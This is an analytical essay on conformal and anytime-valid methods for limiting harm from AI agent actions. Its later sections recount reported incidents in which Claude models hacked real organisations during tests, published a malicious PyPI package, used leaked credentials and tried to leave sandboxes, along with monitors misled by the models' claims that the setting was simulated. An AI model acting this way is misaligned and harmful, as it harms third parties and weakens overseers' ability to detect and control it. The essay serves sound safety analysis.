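A firm that cannot predict how thieves will react can adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. It makes the threshold stricter after a theft and looser after a run of harmless payments, without having to know where the thefts come from. Some methods of this kind keep average harm near the budget over a long stream, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Others test thresholds continuously and use only those that have passed, which gives a stronger guarantee but requires more assumptions and more feedback.

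### A threshold that moves after every payment

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for prediction sets. Their method computes each set for an error level αₜ and then updates that level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. After a miss the level falls, which makes the next set larger. The same rule can move the threshold of a gate:

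τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + γ(α − Lₜ),

where Lₜ is 1 if the gate executed payment t and the payment did harm. With a 1% budget and a step size of 0.01, each executed theft lowers the threshold by 0.0099, and every other payment raises it by 0.0001.

Adding up T of these updates cancels all the thresholds in between, which leaves

average loss = α + (τ_start − τ_end) / (γT).

When the threshold is below zero, the gate executes nothing, so there is no loss and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore cannot fall below −γ, which means the average loss is at most α + (τ_start + γ)/(γT). The extra term shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer.

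The derivation assumes nothing about the payments. They can depend on one another, on the threshold and on the agent's earlier actions, and thieves can choose them with full knowledge of the rule. The rule needs outcomes only for executed payments, because a withheld payment has a loss of zero. The guarantee on the long-run average therefore still holds under the feedback loops that break ordinary calibration.

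But an average over a long stream can hide large early losses. If the threshold begins at 0.60, the extra term is 61/T. The first 61 payments can then all be thefts before the gate closes, provided they score close to zero. At $88,000 each, these thefts would cost the firm about $5.4 million. If thefts then continue at 1% of payments, the average after 100,000 payments is 1.06%, so the gate would appear to work.

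A quiet period creates the same danger later. After 3,000 harmless payments, the threshold is 0.30 higher, although the firm has learned nothing about how a looser gate would perform. If the firm caps the threshold at 1, a bound in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) limits the damage in any stretch of the stream, wherever it starts. For this gate, the bound allows up to 111 thefts in any 1,000 consecutive payments, ten from the budget and 101 from the extra term.

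A larger step size shrinks the extra term but makes the gate erratic. With a step size of 1, a single theft lowers the threshold from 0.60 to −0.39. The gate then withholds every payment for a while, and the threshold takes 99 payments to return to 0.60. A thief whose invoices always pass an open gate succeeds about once in every 100 payments. Harm stays at 1%, but only because the gate keeps closing and reopening, and the scores have little effect on the result.

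Late reports make the problem worse. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments a month and learns of each theft a month after it happens. Until the first report arrives, the rule treats all of the month's payments as harmless and raises the threshold by 0.10, even if every payment the gate executes is a theft.

### A guarantee for decisions, and the fallback it needs

The original version of adaptive conformal inference limits how often a prediction set misses the truth, but not the losses from acting on the prediction. Conformal decision theory, which Jordan Lekeufack, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts how cautious decisions are in response to the losses they cause, without using a prediction set. The update for the payment gate already works this way.

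Decisions can have lasting effects, so the guarantee requires that enough caution eventually brings the loss down. Huang and colleagues call a policy with this property "eventually safe". A gate is eventually safe if there are a value τ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever the gate's threshold stays at or below τ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is below the budget α. The threshold can then fall only a limited distance below τ_safe before it rises again, and the total loss over T steps exceeds αT by at most about (τ_start − τ_safe)/γ + K.

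A gate that withholds payments meets this condition immediately if a withheld payment never does harm. If the loss also counts harm from withholding, such as electricity cut off over unpaid bills, there may be no safe fallback. Suppose that withholding every payment does harm in 3% of cases and the budget is 1%. The rule responds to each harm by withholding more, so the harm rate stays at 3% forever. Lasting damage makes K large. If an agent leaks a password and thieves use it until someone changes it 500 payments later, closing the gate does not stop the harm during those 500 payments.

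Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated highway with 50 other cars. A predictor estimated how close the nearest car would come, and an adaptive margin was meant to cover the estimate's errors 90% of the time. When the estimate plus the margin indicated danger, control switched from a fast driving policy to a cautious one. A run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision.

At the speeds used in training, up to 30 metres per second, runs lasted 33.6 seconds on average with the fast policy and 38.7 seconds with switching. With the limit raised to 50, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds and switching 34.9, but switching lowered the average speed from 36.0 to 25.3 metres per second. The plain switching rule was also much safer than a policy that received the margin as an extra input and learned how to use it, which lasted 20.1 seconds at the higher limit.

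Some runs with switching still ended in a collision. The guarantee covers forecast errors, not crashes, and the cars could not go slower than 20 metres per second, so they could not stop as a fallback. The guarantee is also weak over short periods, because the step size was a tenth of the estimated score range. This makes the extra term about 11/T for T forecasts, or 27.5 percentage points for 40 forecasts.

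### Betting against the claim that a threshold is unsafe

A firm can test whether the evidence so far shows that a particular threshold is safe, instead of moving the threshold after every outcome. But if it recomputes an ordinary 90% confidence limit after every payment and stops when the result looks good, the probability of approving an unsafe threshold rises above 10%, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck.

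Anytime-valid tests solve this problem with an imaginary bet. Take the claim that at least 5% of payments scoring 0.40 or lower are harmful. The firm opens an account with one unit of imaginary money and, before each such payment, chooses a stake λ. A harmless payment multiplies the account by 1 + λα, and a harmful one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α). If the payment is harmful with probability p, the expected multiplier is

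1 + λ(α − p).

When the claim is true, p is at least α, so the account cannot grow on average, however the firm chooses its stakes. By Ville's inequality, an account that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A balance of 10 is therefore evidence against the claim at 90% confidence, even if the firm checks the account after every payment.

The payments do not have to be exchangeable, so the probability p may differ from one payment to the next and depend on everything that came before. But a high balance shows only that the threshold was safe for at least one payment so far. If the threshold was safe in January, the account can grow enough that month to certify the threshold, even if the threshold is unsafe in February.

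### Certifying thresholds while the model is learning

Khosravi and Huo use such bets in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their example is a hospital that runs its own question-answering model and updates it weekly. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. This limit applies at every moment and to this hospital alone, so an average over a whole year or many hospitals would not satisfy it.

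The method keeps one account for each of 15 candidate thresholds and releases answers at the highest threshold whose account has reached a target. With an error limit of 5% and at most a 10% chance of approving any unsafe threshold, the target is about 247 units. At the largest permitted stake, a correct answer adds 2.6% to the account and a wrong one halves it. An account then needs about 212 correct answers in a row to reach the target, and a single wrong answer cancels the gains from about 27 correct ones.

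The paper's betting rule is much slower than betting the largest stake. After an unbroken run of correct answers, it stakes only about a tenth of the permitted maximum, so certification takes about 2,000 correct answers. With a 1% budget, certification takes about 1,090 correct answers at the largest stake and 54,000 under the paper's rule. The firm could shorten the wait by staking more, as Kotte does in a related test, or by crediting the accounts with past cases before the gate goes live, as Khosravi and Huo do. Crediting past cases helps only if they resemble the new ones.

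The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The model and the scores for each round are fixed before the outcome of that round is known. The model may learn from the outcome afterwards.
- A looser threshold never has a lower error rate than a stricter one.
- A certified threshold stays safe, or its error rate drifts by no more than a stated amount before the next reset.
- A check with a definite yes or no covers every answer, including the withheld ones.

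The third assumption matters most when thieves can adapt. The basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate. A second version deletes all certificates at scheduled times and starts again. By the paper's estimate, each restart uses up 100 to 400 rounds.

Under these assumptions, there is at least an 80% probability that the error rate among released answers always stays below the sum of the budget, the drift and an allowance for chance. The allowance falls from about 5.8 percentage points after 1,024 released answers to 0.55 points after 131,000, based on the constants in the proof. A hospital with a 5% contract would have a proven limit of nearly 11% after its first thousand released answers.

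This guarantee limits errors as a share of released answers, whereas an earlier betting method by Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) limits them as a share of all inputs. In a simulation with a 10% error limit, Khosravi and Huo found that the earlier method kept errors to 4.2% of all inputs, but 14.7% of the released answers were wrong.

### How live were the live tests?

The largest set of experiments used eight collections of questions on medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Khosravi and Huo ran 480 streams with budgets from 5% to 30% and counted no violations. The method was often useful at the looser budgets. With a 20% budget on medical exam questions, it released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. But with the 5% budget in the hospital's contract, it released nothing on seven of the eight collections.

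Each stream consisted of 30 shuffled passes through the same questions, so an account can grow on every pass from the same correct answer. This growth is good evidence that a threshold is safe for those questions, but much weaker evidence that it is safe for new ones.

Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the budget in every stream at the main settings. On the medical exam questions, 23.2% of the answers it released were wrong, above the 20% budget. The method was designed to limit wrong released answers as a share of all answers, not just of those released. It released 75.2% of all answers, so this share was 17.4%, within the limit.

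In a second set of experiments, the researchers updated the models during use, fine-tuning them after every 100 questions on answers that had passed the check. The models answered 10,300 questions across five combinations of model and subject. The budgets were loose because the models made many mistakes.

| Subject | Questions answered | Error rate without a gate | Budget | Share released | Error rate among released |
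|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 800 | About 50% | 40% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Medical exams | 2,000 | 28.7% | 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| Health licensing exams | 4,000 | 28.5% | 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| School science | 2,000 | 19.0% | 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| Legal precedents | 1,500 | 38.3% | 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

Khosravi and Huo report no violations in 100 replays of these streams. On the health exams, releasing everything would already have met the 30% budget on average, and with a 25% budget the method released nothing.

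The models changed while they answered the questions, but the researchers compared the gates afterwards. They extended each stream to five times its length by shuffling the recorded questions. Shuffling mixes answers from the early and late versions of the model, which removes much of the drift that the experiment was meant to create. The gate's decisions also never affected the training, because the model learned from every answer that passed the check, whether or not the gate released it. The experiment therefore doesn't test a loop in which executed actions affect what comes next.

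The count of violations is lenient in places. In the mathematics test, the error rate among released answers peaked at 57.7% in at least one replay with a 40% budget. This did not count as a violation because the researchers compared the rate with the budget plus the allowance for chance. Counting began after 500 released answers, when the constants in the proof would put that limit at about 48%, so the researchers seem to have used a larger allowance.

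The theorem also explains less of this result than it seems to. In the mathematics test, the highest safe threshold fell in three of the seven steps between training rounds, and the paper estimates the total drift at about 0.40. If that total is used as the drift of a single uninterrupted period, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 80% for a 40% budget, far above the observed 32.2%.

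A third set of experiments put the questions in orders chosen to be difficult, such as easy ones first and hard ones later. *Conformal Selective Acting* had no violations in 160 streams, while standard conformal risk control had 36 and adaptive conformal inference had 135. However, *Conformal Selective Acting* released nothing in nine of the 16 settings, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it never refused outright. Its success in the other seven is evidence that continuous testing can work under some shifts that cause a fixed threshold to fail.

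None of these streams involved an agent using tools. Zhang and Kang's *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* does cover coding and web-browsing agents, and it estimates risk from the latest 100 outcomes. The paper reports that the estimate covered the true risk 93.7% of the time for coding and 93.9% for browsing, against a target of 95%. No gate acts on the estimate, so it can only raise an alarm, like the drift margin in *ToolChain-CRC*. The reported numbers also deserve little weight, because the paper is inconsistent about its ordinary conformal bound. Each outcome was either safe or unsafe, so the printed formula for that bound can give only 0 or 1, but the paper reports 0.154.

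### Moving a gate to unfamiliar data

Kotte tested a sharper change by calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another. The name-extraction task switched from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and the question-answering task switched from trivia questions to questions typed into Google. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released outputs, but without a gate the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new data.

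A threshold fixed on the old data missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. An adaptive threshold also missed it in 14 of the 16 at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The runs that met the target released almost nothing.

The adaptive result probably comes from a sign error. In Kotte's notation a high score means a reliable output, and the gate releases outputs that score at or above a threshold λ. The printed update is

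λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − errorₜ).

A released error lowers λ, which loosens the gate. The appendix pseudocode has the same sign and release rule, so this is not just a misprint in the main text.

The results fit the reading that errors loosen the gate. When the smallest model moved from news to social media, the adaptive gate withheld only 1% of outputs, although 53% of those it released were wrong. A correctly signed update with a step size of 0.01 would have tightened the gate after each of these errors. If the gate could close completely, this would have kept released errors below about 18% of all outputs over the roughly 1,290 posts. Larger steps also reduced average withholding, from 59% at the smallest step to 26% at the largest, as one would expect under this reading.

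The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference as Gibbs and Candès defined it. Correcting the sign would probably not have met Kotte's target either, because the method limits errors as a share of all inputs, not of released outputs. Kotte also reports that, in 25 tests with data that drifted over time, adaptation cut the number of missed targets from 15 to one. That result comes from an earlier run and is hard to reconcile with an update that loosens the gate after errors.

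Kotte then ran a monitor that receives the outcome of every output, released or not. For each threshold, it keeps an upper limit on the average risk so far that is valid at all times, and it releases outputs only at thresholds whose limit is within the target. Kotte says the monitor is closely related to *Conformal Selective Acting* and *Anytime-valid conformal risk control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) and does not claim that its mathematics is new.

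The monitor met the target in all 16 runs, but only by releasing practically nothing: its average abstention rate was 100% after rounding. The abstention floor was between 33% and 83%, depending on the run. The monitor was useful on easier tasks. With a 10% target, it released 65% of one model's outputs in a data-extraction task, with no errors. With a 40% target, it released 97% of the names that the same model extracted from news, and 25.8% of the released names were wrong. Strict targets would take a long time to certify. Even with a single threshold, the monitor's formula requires about 25,400 outputs without an error to certify a 1% target.

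### The first action after a change

Kotte explains the difference between the adaptive gate and the monitor by what each can observe, and offers a proof. Suppose a method receives outcomes only for the outputs it releases, and the data may change in any way at any time. The method guarantees that, with 90% probability, the error rate among released outputs never exceeds the target. An adversary waits for the first release and makes that output wrong, so the error rate is 100%. The guarantee can therefore hold only if the method's chance of ever releasing anything is at most 10%.

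The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on what the method observes. Suppose the monitor has checked 30,000 harmless payments without executing any of them, and then executes its first. If a thief has waited to make that payment a theft, the harm rate among executed payments is again 100%. The monitor's theorem still holds because it concerns the average risk of all past payments that a threshold would have let through. Kotte makes the stronger claim that the risk among released outputs is controlled under arbitrary shift, which the theorem doesn't establish.

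No kind of feedback about the past can rule out a sudden change at the next action. *Conformal Selective Acting* therefore assumes that a certified threshold stays safe or drifts only a little, and adds an allowance that is largest when few outputs have been released. Adaptive conformal inference and conformal decision theory instead give a weaker guarantee, which limits harm as a share of all proposals over a long period. The 61 thefts at the start are within that limit.

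| Method | Outcomes required | What may change | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive threshold | Executed actions | Anything, if the fallback is safe | Executed-harm rate in the long run |
| *Conformal Selective Acting* | All proposals, or a random share | The model and its scores, if certified thresholds stay nearly safe | Harm rate among executed actions at all times, plus an allowance |
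| Kotte's monitor | All proposals | Anything | Average risk so far of all proposals that a threshold would pass |

Feedback on withheld actions is still valuable. If a gate receives feedback only on executed actions, it receives none once it has closed, so the firm has to risk real harm to find out whether the gate can reopen. If the firm can check withheld payments, it can see that an attack has ended before executing any more payments.

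### Checking an action that nobody executed

In their experiments, Khosravi and Huo checked answers against an answer key. A program can do this even for a withheld answer, because the text still exists. But an action that never took place has no consequences to examine, so the firm needs another way to find out whether it would have done harm.

A firm can often label a payment it has withheld, because whether an account belongs to the supplier doesn't depend on whether the money has left, and an employee can find out with a phone call. A firm whose staff review every withheld payment already has most of these labels. It is more likely to lack information about executed payments, which nobody examines until a supplier complains. Random audits of executed payments would provide that information.

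Khosravi and Huo prove that the test remains valid if the firm chooses at random which outcomes to check and gives each checked outcome proportionally more weight. Checking one in ten makes certification take about ten times as long. In an experiment on mathematics questions, the first certificate came after 705 questions on average instead of 70. The number of streams with a violation rose from one in 20 to six in 20. The guarantee allows violations in up to a fifth of streams, or four in 20, but with only 20 streams the excess could be due to chance.

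Other actions are harder to check. Whether an email to a customer does harm may depend on how the customer reads it, and a tap on "Confirm" may have effects that only the app's operator can see. If the firm can copy the relevant surroundings, it can use a sandbox to see what the action would have done. A language model can judge any action, but the guarantee then covers only the harm that the model detects.

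The remaining option is to execute a few of the withheld actions at random and count the resulting harm against the budget. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments a month and the gate withholds 200. Executing a random 2% of the withheld payments means four a month, which adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the executed-harm rate. A 5% budget requires at least 212 such outcomes, even if all of them are harmless, and collecting them would take 53 months. The certificate would be meaningful only if thieves behaved in much the same way throughout that period.

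## What deployed agents show about the assumptions

The most direct test of these methods would be to measure the harm rate of a conformal gate in everyday use. The papers on CORA, CARB, *Conformal Selective Acting* and the role-specific gate of Rahman and colleagues don't report such a measurement. However, detailed reports exist on agents that ran without conformal gates. These can't show whether a calibrated threshold would have kept the harm rate within its limit, but they show how far an agent's test cases can differ from what it meets later, and whether test cases are likely to include the worst harms.

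### Simulations that were real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

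Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 noted that the company it was targeting was real but attacked anyway, reasoning that a company it could reach, with nearly the same name as the fictional target, must be part of the exercise.

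A firm might calibrate a gate on simulated tests like these. Uploading a malicious package to a simulated repository hurts nobody, so a labeller who records actual consequences will mark it safe. On the real internet, the same command does harm, even if the scorer's input is identical. Reweighting old cases can't correct for this, because the relationship between input and harm has changed. Labellers can avoid the problem by recording what each action would do in a real environment.

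Even with correct labels, estimates of harm can be wrong because an agent's behaviour depends on small details of its surroundings. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points during its attack and changed what the model read. With nothing changed, it acted against the real company's system in about 69% of samples. A domain record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a forceful note in the user's instructions lowered it to zero. A firm that recorded its calibration runs on systems with such banners would therefore underestimate the harm on systems without them. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which can make them behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness of being tested as a limitation of its assessment.

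A random sample of past runs could easily have missed the problem. In its first report, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random calibration sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about a 64% chance of including none of the six. A fourth incident then turned up in runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. That makes seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

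The two rates differ so much because they average over different mixtures of situations. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic cautions that this rate is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. Still, it shows that a low average can depend on a dangerous situation being rare. If one task in 10,000 puts an agent in such a situation and it does harm in 80% of those tasks, the overall harm rate is 0.008%. If a configuration mistake then puts the same agent in that situation in one task in 20, the rate rises to 4%.

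Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than by accident, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### A gate without a harm budget

In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has its own gate. A classifier checks each proposed action that no explicit rule allows and blocks any that match a block rule. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the user has to decide. The gate has no harm budget or conformal calibration, and it was off during the tests.

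Anthropic later applied the gate to the records of the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those of an internal research model that had broken into a third party's system. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, because the classifier's instructions exempt the intended activities of such exercises from blocking. A conformal gate that used this classifier as its scorer would have the same weakness. If its calibration set contained only harmful runs like those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, the threshold could look safe and still let most of the research model's attack through.

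These percentages don't show how much harm would have remained, because the agent can continue after a block. To find out, Anthropic continued a limited number of runs after a blocked action. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the gate blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone.

The agent's own reasoning can also mislead a scorer. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. The difference apparently arose because the reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. The fake administrator's note in *What Can Be Enforced?* had a similar effect, though in that case an attacker wrote the misleading text. Hiding the reasoning from every scorer could miss some attacks, however, because the monitor caught the research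 model's attack only because the model acknowledged the harm in its reasoning.

Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't help much. In one continuation, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was authorised to proceed at 95%, but when asked who had granted the permission, it conceded that it had none. Lin and colleagues found that in recorded runs of four other models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

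### A new model behind an old threshold

Firms replace the model behind an agent far more often than they encounter a misconfigured network. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

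If each scenario is one episode and any such use counts as harm, a firm with a 1% budget needs a threshold for Mythos 5 that lets through only about one in 39 of the harmful episodes. If that threshold lets through the same share for Mythos 5.2, the executed-harm rate falls to 0.08%. This is within budget, but the gate is much stricter than necessary, since it could now let through almost a third of the harmful episodes. A threshold that loose would be dangerous if the firm had to go back to Mythos 5, because the executed-harm rate would be about 12.6%.

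The firm could go over budget even though Mythos 5.2 does harm less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. The old threshold stops a known share of the harm that Mythos 5 does, but the scorer may miss the kind of harm that remains in Mythos 5.2. If all of that harm got low scores, the executed-harm rate would be 3.1%, three times the budget. The general bound for shifted data is too loose to rule this out. The harm rate fell by 35.9 percentage points, so the total variation distance is at least 0.359 and the bound is at least 36.9%, just as if the rate had risen by the same amount.

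A firm also can't infer one kind of harm from another. The table shows how often five models misbehaved in two of Anthropic's simulated tests.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the first rate rose while the second fell. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models, but other results also moved in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every test of hidden instructions, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A firm with separate risk budgets for injected instructions and misuse by its own users would have to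 check both.

A developer's general safety tests may not reveal that a threshold is out of date. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had early training exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible. The other version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

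The safest course for a firm is therefore to treat its guarantee as void when the model changes and to label new episodes on its own tasks. This is practical for a 1% risk budget, which requires at least 99 episodes, but less so for much smaller budgets, which require many more.

### Thirty thousand episodes without harm

A firm may want evidence that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes. If n independent episodes contain no harm, the exact binomial limit at 95% confidence is

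1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 labelled episodes, all of them harmless. If one episode is harmful, the firm needs about 47,400.

At 1,000 episodes a month, collecting 30,000 takes two and a half years, and few models stay in use unchanged for that long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, little more than three months after the company first disclosed the incident with Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 came out in between. A firm that gets 3,000 episodes from each version can show at best that harm occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes.

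The episodes also have to be independent, and agent runs often aren't. In Opus 4.7's incident, the model mistook the same company for the target in four runs of the same exercise. If a firm repeats every task four times and the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, 30,000 episodes are only as informative as 7,500, and the limit is one in 2,500.

Labelling such runs by hand is hardly possible. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely had more than 2,000 actions. Anthropic used a simple filter to select 9.2 million transcripts and had Claude review them. If an automatic labeller finds only half of the harmful episodes, 30,000 episodes without a detected harm support a limit of one harmful episode in 5,000, instead of one in 10,000.

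### When one episode outweighs the rest

A yes-or-no label gives the attack through PyPI the same weight as an email sent to the wrong colleague, so a limit on how often harm occurs is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents, which involved a handful of runs.

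Grading losses by severity only partly solves the problem, because many small losses can have the same average as one enormous loss. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss among the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

The method can be applied to text, for example to limit toxic replies. A language model writes several candidate replies to each prompt, and an automatic scorer discards those that score above a threshold. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the remaining replies, or zero if none remain. This loss is monotone in the threshold, so Chen and colleagues can choose the threshold as in risk-controlling prediction sets, but with an upper confidence limit on the tail average of the loss instead of the overall average.

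To see what this would add for a payment agent, compare two gates, each of which executes 10,000 payments.

| Average loss over | Gate A: 100 payments lose $100 each | Gate B: one payment loses $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | $1 | $1 |
| Worst 1% | $100 | $100 |
| Worst 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Worst 0.01% | $100 | $10,000 |

Harm is a hundred times less frequent with gate B, but the gates have the same average loss and the same average over the worst 1% of payments. Whenever harm is rarer than the chosen tail, the tail average is the overall average divided by the size of the tail, so ordinary conformal risk control with graded losses already limits it. Tail control helps only when the tail is smaller than the share of harmful payments. But the worst 0.01% of 10,000 payments is a single payment, which is very little evidence for a confidence limit.

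The theorem behind the main method also holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. It assumes that prompts are independent and that losses vary continuously, but most actions of a payment agent have a loss of exactly zero. Ignoring this can be dangerous. The upper confidence limit is the observed tail average plus a margin computed from the spread of the observed losses. If all losses in the calibration set are zero, both parts are zero, so the upper limit is zero even for a threshold that lets every action through. Chen and colleagues also describe more cautious limits that are valid for any number of cases. These allow for losses larger than any observed, up to a maximum possible loss that the user must supply.

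When the worst harm is absent from the data, the upper limit on the average loss depends largely on the largest possible loss. After 30,000 harmless episodes, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 episodes is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. If the largest possible loss is $10 million, the average loss could be $1,000 per episode. If a rule outside the agent caps the loss at $10,000 per episode, the same data limit the average to about $1. Without the cap, collecting ten times as many harmless episodes would only lower the limit to about $100.

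But such a rule has to work in practice. According to the instructions in all four tests, the tests were cut off from the internet. They were not, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if they had been cut off as intended.
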